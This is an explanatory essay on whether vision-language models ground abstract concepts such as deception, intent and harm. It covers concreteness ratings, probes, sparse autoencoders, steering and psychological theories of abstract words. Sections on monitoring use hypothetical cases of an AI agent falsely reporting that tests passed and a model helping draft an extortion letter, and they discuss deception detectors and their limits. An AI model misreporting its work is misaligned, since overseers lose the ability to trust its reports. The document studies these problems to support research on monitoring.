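# Whether multimodal AI models ground abstract concepts such as intent, deception and harm

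## What does it mean for a model to ground a concept?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces either text or a shared numerical description of both. Engineers train these models on very large collections of pictures and accompanying text, from which the models learn which words go with which visible things. Researchers call the result grounding, which means a link between a representation inside the model and what it represents, beyond its links to other words. This link is easy to describe for a word like "banana", because photographs of bananas share many visual features and people label them "banana", so a network can learn the association. It is harder to describe for deception, intent and harm, which have no characteristic look, and much of AI safety depends on these concepts.

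Detecting an object in a photograph is a different kind of task from detecting an intention. If a photograph shows a man in a kitchen holding a knife, a model can detect the knife from its shape, shine and position. But the man may be about to slice an onion or attack his brother, and photographs of the two situations could match almost pixel for pixel, because the difference lies in what he plans, what happened a minute earlier and who is standing outside the frame. A frightened face at the edge of the picture might be a sign of an intention to harm, but the model would still have to connect that sign to the intention.

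People who run AI systems have good reason to want a detector for harm rather than for particular objects. A knife detector would go off at cookery videos and miss a photograph of a school gate sent with a polite question about when the guards change shifts. Operators also need to monitor the model's own conduct, because companies let vision-language models (VLMs) operate computers from screenshots, and what a model writes about its own actions may be untrue. One proposal is to read concepts such as deception from the model's internal activity while it works. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith and Chughtai, 2025) describes the goal as predicting when a system is strategically deceptive without necessarily needing evidence from its behaviour. This could work only if the model has a stable internal pattern for deception, and in a VLM that pattern would also have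 to appear when the evidence is an image.

### Three ways to join images to text

Most current VLMs begin by turning images and text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. An image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. The model also splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that transform them. An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer for a given piece of input. VLMs differ in where they combine the image and text vectors.

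CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, processes images and text separately and compares them only at the end. One encoder turns a whole image into a single vector, and another turns a whole caption into a vector of the same length. Given a batch of four images and their four captions, training raises the similarity of the four true pairs and lowers it for the twelve false ones. Afterwards, a user can compare a photograph with "a photo of a knife" and "a photo of a spoon" and choose the caption that scores higher. CLIP doesn't generate text, so it learns about a word only insofar as the word helps match captions to pictures. "Knife" helps a great deal, while "intends" helps only to the extent that people who intend things look different from people who don't, or stand in different places.

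LLaVA, a research model from 2023, feeds the picture to a language model. CLIP's image encoder produces a vector for each patch of the picture, and a small trained network converts each one into a vector of the same size as the language model's word vectors. These image tokens go into the same sequence as the tokens of the user's question, and every layer of the language model processes both. The language model has already learned about fraud, bluffing and alibis from text, but the design doesn't guarantee that a picture of a card trick will produce activations that connect to any of that knowledge.

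Llama 3.2 Vision, which Meta released in 2024, leaves the picture out of the token sequence and adds cross-attention layers between the existing layers of a language model. In a cross-attention layer, each text position computes a weighted average of the image vectors, with more weight on those that match what the position currently encodes, and adds the result to its own activation. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, describe these models as Llama 3.1 text models fitted with a vision adapter and then trained on multimodal data. The adapter brings the 8-billion-parameter model to 11 billion parameters and the 70-billion-parameter model to 90 billion. Researchers can therefore compare a language model with a version of itself that has been trained on images. But Meta said that it left the language model's weights unchanged while it trained the adapter, so a prompt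 without a picture should pass through much the same computation in both models, and any difference between them on text alone needs an explanation.

The design also determines which representations a monitor could use. CLIP produces one vector per image. In LLaVA, image tokens have their own activations at every layer of the language model, while in Llama 3.2 Vision, any information the language model takes from the image appears in the activations at text positions.

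### Concreteness ratings

Psychologists normally measure how abstract a word is by asking people to rate it. Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman (2014) published the largest English collection of these ratings in *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*. In early 2013 they recruited US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate lists of about 300 words each. After excluding careless answers and non-native speakers, they had 4,237 raters, or about 25 for each word. They kept the 37,058 single words and 2,896 two-word expressions, such as "zebra crossing", that at least 85% of raters knew.

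The scale runs from 1 (abstract, language based) to 5 (concrete, experience based). The instructions say that a concrete word refers to something people can experience directly through their senses or actions, and is most easily explained by pointing or demonstrating. To explain "sweet" you could have someone eat sugar, to explain "jump" you could jump, and to explain "couch" you could show a picture of one. An abstract word, such as "justice", has a meaning that depends on language and is most easily explained with other words. The scale therefore assumes that people get from language what they do not get from experience. A low rating records the raters' judgment that a word's meaning depends on language, not how they actually learned the word.

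The ratings below are a selection from the collection, covering words related to safety and a few others for comparison. They come from the original paper, a public copy of the *concreteness ratings* on the model and dataset sharing site Hugging Face, and *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025), which uses the same norms.

| Word | Mean concreteness (1–5) |
|---|---|
| bicycle | 4.89 |
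| paramedic | 4.74 |
| bloodstained | 4.37 |
| sailing | 4.17 |
| conspirator | 2.37 |
| spitefulness | 1.80 |
| loving | 1.73 |
| untruthfulness | 1.73 |
| justice | 1.45 |

*Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts* (Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli, 2024) uses "banana" as an example of a concrete noun and takes its 500 concrete nouns from those rated between 4.85 and 5.00 for concreteness. Its 500 abstract nouns are rated between 1.07 and 1.96, a range that includes "untruthfulness" and "spitefulness". A separate set of norms in Concepticon, an online catalogue of word lists, shows the same gap on a scale that evidently goes higher than 5, with a mean of 6.87 for *knife* and 2.59 for *harmful*.

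Harm-related words span most of the concreteness scale. A bloodstain or a paramedic is about as concrete as a bicycle, while the motive behind a harmful act is nearly as abstract as justice. A model could do very well on the concrete concepts and have nothing beyond word associations for the abstract ones, and an average score over "harm-related concepts" would hide this.

The concreteness ratings have known faults. Brysbaert and colleagues told raters to consider all the senses and their own actions, but raters relied largely on sight and touch. Concreteness correlated at 0.45 with how strongly people experience a word through vision and at 0.41 with touch, but at −0.26 with hearing, so "deafening" was rated 1.41, below "justice". This bias may even be convenient for work on images, since the ratings measure something close to visibility. A more serious problem is that "loving" is rated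 far below "sailing", although, as Brysbaert and colleagues point out, many more of their raters will have experienced love than will have sailed. Similarly, nearly everyone has lied and been lied to, so a rating of 1.73 for "untruthfulness" is poor evidence that people know it only through language.

Critics have also doubted whether there is a single scale. The ratings cluster near the two ends, whereas a single graded quantity would normally have most words in the middle. Others argue that "abstract" is too coarse a category to be very useful, because it includes words for mental states, emotions and mathematics. "Intent" and "logarithm" may both be hard to photograph for unrelated reasons, and a finding about abstract words in general need not apply to the few that matter for safety.

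The mean can also hide disagreement. Every rater gave "sled" a 5. Ratings for "shopkeeping" have a mean of 3.18 and a standard deviation of 1.19, which is large on a five-point scale. "Bloodstained" has a high mean but almost the same spread. Tater and colleagues left out mid-scale nouns because people find them harder to judge. This makes their experiments cleaner, but they provide little evidence about words like "conspirator".

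### One word, many instances

The raters scored each word for concreteness without seeing it in a sentence or knowing its part of speech, as *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* (2023) notes, so a person rating "lie" may think of a falsehood or of lying on a bed. Reijnierse et al. (2019) argue that this threatens the validity of the ratings when one meaning of a word is more concrete than another, as is typically the case with metaphors. They give the example of "device", which can mean a machine or a stratagem.

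Newer work tries to account for context. Knupleš, Frassinelli and colleagues, in *Literally Concrete or Figuratively Abstract?*, collected ratings for 5,814 combinations of a verb and its object in three languages. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) examined the internals of language models from four families and found that they encode concreteness along a consistent direction, meaning a line through the space of activations along which some concept or tendency varies. This direction separates literal from figurative uses of the same noun, so the models represent a difference that a fixed rating per word cannot express.

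Even one sense of a word still covers very different cases. Harm includes both a burned hand and a pension lost to fraud. A photograph can show a forged signature next to the real one, but it can't show that someone deceived by leaving out a fact. A model might have good visual grounding for the burn and the forgery but none for the lost pension or the omission. The question of whether the model grounds harm would then have no single answer.

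Pictures of abstract things are also scarcer. Tater and colleagues searched for 500 images of each noun in a collection of 100 million tagged items from the photo site Flickr. They found enough for 463 of their 500 concrete nouns but only 151 of the abstract ones. Even when pictures exist, they may not help. The images for "allegiance" resembled one another but did not represent the concept informatively.

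However, the same feature inside a model can respond to both concrete and abstract instances of a concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, found features that respond both to computer code with a security hole and to general discussion of security holes.

### Four claims behind the word "grounded"

The symbol grounding problem is an old question in cognitive science about how symbols could get their meaning if only other symbols define them. In research on models, the meaning of "grounding" has shifted. Roy and colleagues remark that it can mean different things depending on the modality, the interaction and the evaluation method. The claim that a VLM grounds an abstract concept may mean any of four things: that information about the concept can be decoded from the model's activations, that text and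 images evoke the same representation, that the representation affects what the model does, or that the representation's content resembles what people have from experience.

This section uses threat as its example. Suppose a VLM receives a photograph of a man with a baseball bat leaning over a shop counter towards the owner and, on another occasion, the sentence "He told the owner it would be a shame if the place burned down."

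The concept of threat is decodable if a researcher can tell from the model's activations whether the input contains a threat. This can be true even if the other three claims are false. A simple classifier might identify threatening sentences almost perfectly but fail on the photograph, and the pattern it relies on might play no part in the model's reply. Even a model that has never processed an image can pass a decodability test, because threatening sentences have telltale wording. Decodability is the weakest of the four claims, and on its own it may not count as grounding.

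A representation is shared if the photograph and the sentence produce the same pattern in the model, or nearly the same. CLIP is trained towards this for whole images and whole captions. But a photograph and its caption can match because both involve a man, a bat and a shop, and they would match just as well if the man were a customer buying the bat. To show that the model shares a representation of threat itself, an experimenter has to compare the photograph with one that has the same objects but no threat. Even then, the pattern might not influence the model's reply. If a picture and a sentence do share a pattern for threat, some method can decode it, though a given classifier can still miss it if it is applied to the wrong layer or is too simple.

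To show that a representation affects behaviour, researchers change it and watch the output. Suppose they add a vector to the activations and the model begins to warn the shop owner to call the police. The vector affects behaviour, but ordinary threats, whether in words or pictures, may hardly ever produce it. In that case, the researchers have put the model into a state it seldom enters by itself, and anyone using that vector to detect threats would find very few.

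Likeness to human experience concerns which things a concept is tied to, and how strongly. It does not require the model to feel anything. For the shop owner, the threat comes with fear, a guess at what the man wants and a memory of what happened to the shop next door. A model can learn from text alone to place "threat" close to fear and coercion and to rate it as people do. Its ratings could closely match human ones even if the photograph evokes none of these associations, a classifier at the chosen layer cannot detect them, and the model helps draft an extortion letter.

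The four criteria differ in importance for someone building a monitor. At minimum, the concept must be decodable from the model's internal representations. A monitor that learns from text but has to work on screenshots and photographs also needs a representation shared between text and images. If the representation affects the model's behaviour, that is a reason to think the model uses it and could not easily drop it without behaving differently. Similarity to human concepts affects which cases the monitor catches. For example, a monitor that relies on a representation of threat with no link to coercion will probably miss polite threats.

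Studies often describe their results in language that suggests a different claim from the one they support. Roy and colleagues present their comparison of text models and vision models as a test of visual grounding. They measure accuracy on written questions, the clustering of word representations, patterns of attention, and agreement with human concreteness ratings. Such results can provide evidence about whether training with pictures changed how the model handles words, and about how closely the model resembles people. Because the prompts contain no images, the results cannot show that the model represents a photograph and a matching description in the same way.

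### Probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. Call the activation h, a list of numbers. The probe has a list of weights w, equally long, and one further number b, and it computes

score = w·h + b

where w·h means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. To obtain w and b, the researcher runs the model on many inputs with known labels, say threatening and harmless messages, stores the activations, and adjusts the weights until the scores separate the two groups. The model itself stays as it was. The test comes afterwards, on inputs that the probe has not had before.

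This example uses activations with three entries, though real ones have thousands. Let w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5. A message with activation h = (2, −1, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.0, and one with h = (0.5, 1, 1) scores 0.75 + 0.5 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.25. With the cut-off at zero, the probe flags only the first message. The logistic function converts the scores to probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.22.

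Because the cut-off is a choice, researchers often report the AUC, which does not depend on it. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if two threatening messages score 1.0 and 0.2 and two harmless ones score 0.4 and −1.25, the threatening message scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. When real threats are rare, a detector with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms.

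A probe finds whatever separates the two groups of examples it learned from. If all the threatening messages in the training set were in capital letters, the probe may have learned to detect capital letters rather than threats.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels, whereas a probe needs someone to name the concept in advance. An SAE is a second, small network trained to represent a model's activations using a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these items features and usually name them after the inputs that activate them most.

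In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the first step computes for each feature i an activity

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

which has the form of a probe's score, with one addition: ReLU replaces every negative result by zero. The second step tries to rebuild the activation by adding up one direction dᵢ per feature, each multiplied by its activity, plus a constant vector. Training penalises two things at once, the squared difference between h and its reconstruction, and the total activity of the features. The second penalty makes it expensive to have many features on at the same time, and this is what keeps the description short.

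Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. The dictionaries included features for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science, as well as for sarcasm, deception and power-seeking. The dictionaries learned only from text, but some features also responded to matching images, which is the kind of evidence needed to support a claim about shared representations.

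The method can miss concepts and mislabel features. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionary may leave out up to 35%, which could include the concept of interest. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A person or another model labels each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and the label may fit inputs that activate it weakly less well. Templeton and colleagues therefore checked, for a few features, whether the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and whether changing the feature changes the output accordingly.

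### Steering

The second check is an example of steering, which means adding to or fixing part of a model's activations to see how its output changes. In the simplest form, the researcher replaces the activation h at some layer with h + a·v while the model is producing its answer, where v is a chosen vector and a is its strength. With an SAE, the researcher can instead hold a single feature at a chosen value and leave the others alone. Templeton and colleagues report that manipulating features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bias influenced the model's outputs.

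Adding half of w to the harmless message's activation, h = (0.5, 1, 1), changes it to (1.25, 1.25, 0) and raises the probe's score from −1.25 to 2.0, so the probe now classifies the message as a threat. The score would rise whatever the model does with the new activation, because moving an activation along w always raises w·h. Only a change in the model's answer, such as a warning that was not there before, is evidence that the model uses the direction.

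A large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction will disturb its output, so an experiment should compare the chosen vector with random vectors of the same length and check that the effect is specific to the concept. If adding the "threat" vector makes the model refuse to give a pancake recipe, the vector may represent refusal more than threats.

### A concept in the input and a state of the model

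All three tools can find a representation of deception in a model that is not deceiving anyone. If a user pastes in a swindler's email and asks for a summary, a competent model will represent the swindle, since it could not summarise the email otherwise, but its summary may be honest. The same model, working as a programming agent, might report that all tests have passed when it has not run any, in a conversation that is entirely about software and never mentions lies. Deception is a concept in the input in the first case, but may be a state of the model in the second. A monitor that learned from swindlers' emails could easily flag the honest summary and miss the false report. Templeton and colleagues give the same warning about their deception features, noting that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

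How much this matters depends on the concept. A monitor for harm is often meant to detect harm in the input, such as a wound in a picture or a request for a poison. Intent is more complicated because it can belong to the person in the photograph, the user who sent it or the model that answers, and a direction for "intent to harm" might track the intent of any of them. People who build monitors for deception mostly care about the model's own state.

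Researchers usually produce examples by instructing a model to lie in one set of prompts and to tell the truth in another. The word "lie" then appears in only one set, so the topic of deception and the state of being deceptive change together, and a probe can score well by detecting the instruction. A cleaner test would vary the two independently, for example by including honest answers about fraud and deceptive answers about the weather.

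That requires deceptive answers that nobody told the model to give, and good grounds for calling them deceptive. Smith and Chughtai argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that there are concrete obstacles to collecting them. The agent's false report about the tests shows one difficulty. The agent could have lied or lost track of what it had run, and the report would read the same either way.

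## What do theories of human concepts predict for deception, intent and harm?

Psychologists have argued for half a century about how people understand words for things they cannot point to. Their theories differ on how much this understanding depends on language and how much on the senses, action and feeling, so they also differ on what a model could gain from pictures.

Suppose a woman selling her car winds back the odometer from 140,000 miles to 40,000, and a buyer reads the dial and believes it. Deceiving someone in this way takes an agent (the seller), a false signal (the dial), a belief (the buyer's, about the mileage) and a purpose (to make him pay more). If the odometer had broken by itself, the buyer would be mistaken, but nobody would have deceived him. If he knew about the trick, she would have tried to deceive him and failed. A photograph can show the woman, the man and the dial,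 but not that she wants him to believe the reading.

Intent is one part of deception. Deception often causes harm, such as the money a deceived buyer loses, but harm can also occur without deception, as with a burn.

### Dual coding and context availability

Allan Paivio's dual coding theory dates from 1971. Clark and Paivio (1991), in *Dual Coding Theory and Education*, describe a verbal system, which handles words one after another, and a nonverbal system of images, which can hold a whole scene at once. Their "images" include sounds, movements and bodily sensations such as a racing heart. Referential connections join a word to its images, while associative connections join words to words and images to images. "Blackboard" has strong referential connections, whereas "success" and "effort" name nothing tangible and are less likely to evoke an image of a specific thing.

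On this account, "deceive" gets most of its meaning from other words, such as "lie", "believe" and "false". It may also evoke an image of a hand behind a dashboard or a sinking feeling in the stomach, but the image of the hand would fit "repair" equally well. An image can represent "harm" more easily when the harm is a burn than when it is fraud.

The main evidence for the theory is that people remember concrete words better than abstract ones and usually recognise them faster. Studies of brain damage provide some evidence too. Most patients who lose one kind of word lose the abstract ones, but a few lose only the concrete ones, which would be odd if concrete words simply had everything abstract words have and more. Brain imaging gives the theory weaker support. *The representation of abstract words* (Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues, 2011) lists several studies in which concrete words produced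 extra activity in areas for higher-level vision, and a longer list of studies that found no region more active for concrete words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory's empirical status as controversial.

Paula Schwanenflugel's context availability model assumes a single verbal code, without the second system, and explains the difficulty of abstract words by how hard it is to think of a context for them. Concrete words have stronger and denser links to what a person already knows. *Are the concepts of emotion special?* notes that they also tend to have more specific contexts, while abstract words appear in many different ones. "Odometer" brings a dashboard to mind, but "deceive" fits a car sale, a marriage, a chess game and a false passport, so a person who meets the word alone has to pick one. If the model is right, a paragraph about the car sale would help a person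 understand "deceive" as well as a picture would. Schwanenflugel and Edward Shoben reported in 1983 that people read abstract sentences more slowly than concrete ones when the sentences stood alone, but not when a helpful paragraph came first.

Recordings of the brain's electrical activity seem to conflict with this model, which implies that concrete words should be easier to fit into their context than abstract words. Concrete words produce a larger N400, a wave that peaks roughly 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Researchers usually interpret a larger N400 as a sign that the word was harder to fit into its context.

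Kousta and colleagues tested both theories. If pictures or contexts explain why concrete words are easier, then concrete and abstract words that match on both should be equally easy. They chose 40 words of each kind, matched on how easily people can imagine them and think of a context for them, and on other properties such as length and frequency. Fifty-eight people then decided as fast as they could whether strings of letters were real words. They recognised the abstract words faster, in 568 milliseconds on average, compared with 590 for the concrete words. Abstract words also had a small advantage in a statistical analysis of 903 words from a separate database.

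A 22-millisecond difference in recognition time falls far short of a theory of what words mean, and Kousta and colleagues point out that people still recognise concrete words faster when the word lists are not matched. But neither theory allows for an advantage for abstract words, so abstract words must have something that both theories leave out.

### Emotion as a ground for abstract words

Kousta and colleagues argue that emotion is the missing element. In the theory they developed with Gabriella Vigliocco, every concept combines information from language with information from experience, which includes feelings as well as perception and movement. Sensory and motor information usually dominates in concrete concepts, while abstract concepts rely more on feeling and language.

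They supported this with two more experiments. The advantage for abstract words vanished when they used 774 emotionally neutral words. With 480 words ranging from very unpleasant to very pleasant, the advantage appeared only when they left emotion ratings out of the statistical model. They also propose that feelings help children start learning abstract words, because "happy" shows a child that a word can name something inside a person. Across 2,120 words, people learned emotional abstract words earlier than neutral ones, but emotional value explained just under 8% of the variation in when people learned abstract words.

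This theory fits "harm" well, because pain and fear are among the most direct experiences. It fits "deceive" only partly. The buyer will be angry when a mechanic tells him the true mileage, and so will a child who finds that her brother has tricked her out of a sweet. But theft and insults also make people angry, so anger doesn't distinguish deception from other wrongs. People also feel it only after they discover the deception, since someone who is successfully deceived feels nothing unusual at the time. The theory fits "intent" least, because an intent may be friendly, hostile or neither, so no particular feeling goes with it.

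### Simulating a situation

In his 1999 theory of perceptual symbols, Lawrence Barsalou proposed that a person thinks about a thing by partly re-enacting the brain states that went with perceiving it, handling it or feeling something about it. Traces of past experience become active again in new combinations, not as pictures in the head, and mostly without the person noticing.

Barsalou's account of abstract concepts is especially relevant to deception because he used truth and falsity as examples. If someone tells you that there is a balloon above a cloud, you simulate that scene, look at the sky and compare the two. A match is an instance of truth, and a mismatch is an instance of falsity. The abstract concept covers the whole episode, including the comparison, which happens inside the person, where a camera can't record it.

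The same method gives a fairly full account of the car sale, with a place for each of the four ingredients. To understand that the seller deceives the buyer, you simulate what she knows (140,000 miles) and what he sees (40,000), compare them, and then simulate her wish that he rely on the odometer. Dual coding and the emotion theory cover only what "deceive" makes a person picture or feel, whereas this account includes how the parts relate.

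Barsalou and Katja Wiemer-Hastings found some support when they asked people to describe nine words of varying abstractness. People talked more about mental states, events and other people for "truth", "freedom" and "invention" than for "bird", "car" and "sofa". The evidence that people simulate is more mixed. *How direct is the link between words and images?* (Shahmohammadi, Heitmeier and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Karen Solomon and Barsalou in which people checked whether things had certain properties. Perceptual qualities such as size best explained how long the answers took and how many were wrong, but only when people couldn't find the answer through word association. People seem to rely on word association when they can and simulate when they can't.

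*Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* provides a stronger objection. Sighted people in the study made fine distinctions between words such as "flash" and "sparkle", which should force them to simulate if any task does. Yet activity in their early visual areas was at or below resting level for all spoken words. A defender of the theory could reply that the re-enactment happens elsewhere in the brain or is too faint for the scanner to detect, but either reply makes the theory harder to test.

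"Intent" raises a different difficulty, because to simulate the seller's wish, you must already be able to recognize wishing in yourself and distinguish it from hoping or expecting. That ability is a large part of having the concept, and the theory largely assumes it.

### Words as social tools, and metaphors

Anna Borghi and Ferdinand Binkofski start from how people learn abstract words. The members of a concrete category resemble one another, so a child can group knives by looking at them and using them. A false odometer, a forged signature and a well-timed silence have nothing visible in common. People learn to group them through the word "deceive" and how others use it, so learners need others to explain the word and correct them, and adults still do when in doubt. Borghi and Binkofski therefore call their theory "words as social tools".

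Some of the evidence comes from experiments with invented words. Borghi and colleagues found that people responded relatively faster with the hand for concrete words and with the voice for abstract ones, which they take as a trace of learning through speech. Alternatively, people may talk to themselves silently whenever a task is hard, so the mouth's involvement would reflect the effort of answering rather than the meaning of the word. The theory still seems plausible for how people learn "deceive", because children often discover that somebody tricked them when an adult tells them so.

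George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argue in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that abstract concepts derive from bodily experience through metaphor. People talk about throwing ideas around, as if ideas were objects, and about feeling up or down. English speakers also describe knowing as seeing, and so describe deceiving as blocking sight, as when they talk about covering up a fraud, pulling the wool over someone's eyes or seeing through a lie. A model that better grasps sight and concealment might then understand deception better, even if it learned from pictures in which nobody deceives anyone.

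Kousta and colleagues accept that metaphors play a role in some abstract domains, but describe it as controversial whether metaphors create abstract concepts or only give structure to content that people already have. The car sale suggests that they only give structure. To see that covering a dent with a rug is like covering up a fraud, a person must know that the fraud hides a fact from someone who would otherwise believe differently, and this is most of what "deceive" means. Minervino, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind*, point out that the metaphor theory predicts that people blind from birth will lag behind sighted people in understanding visual metaphors. The few earlier studies they cite found no difference between blind and sighted people in understanding metaphorical expressions.

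### What people list for abstract words

Researchers can weigh these theories by asking people what abstract words bring to mind. In *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*, Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018) had 60 German speakers write down about four properties, situations or associations for each abstract noun they were given. Ten people responded to each of the 296 nouns. Two coders sorted the answers into types and agreed on about 77% of them. For "sympathy", for example, "hug" counts as sensorimotor, "joy" as an internal state, "friends" as social and "sun" as a mere verbal association.

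| Type of content | Average share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sensory or motor | 33.7% |
| Internal states and emotions | 32.5% |
| Verbal associations, including other abstract words | 26.0% |
| Social situations | 7.8% |

Only about a quarter of the answers were verbal associations, which doesn't fit well with the view that the meaning of abstract words is entirely linguistic. Visual properties made up 14.8% of all answers, movement 13.1%, and sound 2.9%. If these answers reflect what people think of when they hear an abstract noun, pictures could directly supply about a seventh of it, and perhaps more if they also convey movement or mood.

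Nouns varied widely around these averages. Sensory or motor answers ranged from none for some nouns to 91.6% for one. Harpaintner and colleagues sorted most of the nouns into three groups. The largest had 131 nouns, including "observation" and "fitness", and leaned towards the senses and movement. In a group of 113, which included "argument", "criticism" and "nightmare", internal states made up 44% of the answers and social situations 11.5%. Verbal associations dominated only in the smallest group, where they made up about half the answers for 42 nouns such as "theory" and "dignity". "Deception" would probably belong with "argument", since it sets two people against each other, but this is a guess. Separate raters put "assassination" among the most concrete of the 296 nouns, at 4.07 on a six-point scale, and "honour" near the bottom, at 1.40.

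The low figure for social content may not count against the words-as-social-tools theory, which mainly concerns how people acquire a word. People may still know a word after forgetting how they learned it. The coding may also understate the social share. For example, "jealous" describes an internal state, but that state always involves another person.

More generally, such lists don't show whether someone who writes "loud" for "argument" is mentally replaying a quarrel or simply knows that the words go together. Harpaintner and colleagues say that their study cannot formally decide between the theories, and *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* warns against treating property lists as a verbatim readout of what is in the mind, since some parts of a meaning are hard to put into words. The lists still provide a human profile to compare with a model's. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis,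 Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found that the best of 21 language models correlated with the human profile at only 0.37.

### What people blind from birth know about seeing

If people needed sight to understand words about sight, those blind from birth would have a limited understanding of "glimpse" and "sparkle". Philosophers from Locke onwards expected this, and in the 1930s the educational psychologist Thomas Cutsforth called blind people's use of such words "verbalisms" because he thought the words were meaningless to them.

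Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, tested this with 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people. Each participant spent six to eight hours rating about 2,000 pairs of verbs for similarity in meaning. Their ratings were compared with those of another 266 sighted people, recruited online. For verbs of looking, average ratings correlated with the online group's at 0.81 for the blind participants and 0.84 for the sighted participants. For verbs of shining and flashing, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.91, respectively. Both groups distinguished brief looks such as "peek" and "glance" from long ones such as "stare", and steady light from flickering light.

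Bedny and colleagues also recount an older study by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman of a blind four-year-old called Kelly. When they asked Kelly to keep her mother from seeing an object, she put it in her pocket. Kelly had never seen anything, but she knew how to hide a fact from a sighted person, which is a good part of what a deceiver has to know.

Bedny and colleagues think it unlikely that blind people merely learn which words occur together. Similarity ratings of this kind predict how people perform on other tasks, such as deciding whether a robin is a bird; blind people define visual words sensibly and use them properly in conversation; and the same brain regions respond in blind and sighted people when they draw inferences from sentences about seeing. The first two reasons are weaker in a comparison with AI, because language models also categorise birds and hold sensible conversations.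 *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes a finding that may be more telling. In blind adults, the brain responds differently to "rainbow" than to either "freedom" or "rain", which they can feel and hear, so blind people apparently don't treat visual words as abstract ones.

Language leaves out some information about the world. Blind and sighted people agree that elephants are larger than bears, but in a study that *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes, only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. People seldom say whether bears or cows are bigger. Sighted people also tend to judge red to be heavier than yellow, and Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found a weaker form of the same tendency in people blind from early in life. Language does teach more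 than isolated facts about colour, however. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why.

A person can know what an intention is and still fail to notice one. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* (Sak-Wernicka, 2015) tested how well blind and sighted adults recognised the intentions, feelings and beliefs of people in natural conversations. The groups differed in which mental states they recognised, but not in their ability to reason about other minds. Sak-Wernicka suggests that this is because blind people get less information about what others are thinking during a conversation, since they can't see cues such as a smirk. Similarly, images might help a VLM detect deception without adding anything to its concept of deception.

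A text-only model also lacks much more than a blind person does. Kelly had hands, a pocket, a mother and things she wanted to keep, and she had intentions before she had a word for them. The research on blindness shows that language can replace most of what one sense teaches about words when a person has the other senses and a life among people, but it doesn't show that language could replace all the senses and that social life at once.

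### Can text alone carry meaning?

Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never reaches anything the characters are about. Harnad proposed connecting some symbols directly to the ability to recognise things and building the others from those. For example, a person who can recognise horses and stripes, and learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra at first sight.

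This suggests a way to ground "deceive" by first grounding the agent, the signal, the belief and the purpose, and then combining them. Photographs could ground the woman and the dial, but they don't supply the belief and purpose that make the sale a fraud.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic forms and the communicative intents behind them, which usually concern something outside language, and they argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns and eventually replaces one of them. It can keep up small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to make out of some sticks,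 it cannot give a useful answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

Language models now give decent advice about fending off a bear with sticks, so the argument was a poor forecast of what training on text can achieve. It is harder to refute as a claim about whether a model's words refer to anything, because a system could give a good answer even if its words meant something only to the reader.

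One reply is that people have already done the grounding, and text carries it. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get around Harnad's problem without solving it, by using content from people who do have contact with the world. They express the dependence formally. For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of propositions that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable human content, and let P_AI(h) be the set that a reader draws from the model's answer. The model is sound in that situation if

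P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

or in words, if its answer contains nothing that the human content doesn't support. Soundness in this sense is not truth. Suppose the seller has also forged the service records, so that every document puts the mileage at 40,000. A model that reads the documents and answers "40,000" is sound and wrong. The buyer could at least take the car to a mechanic, whereas the model in this analysis reaches the world only through what people have written.

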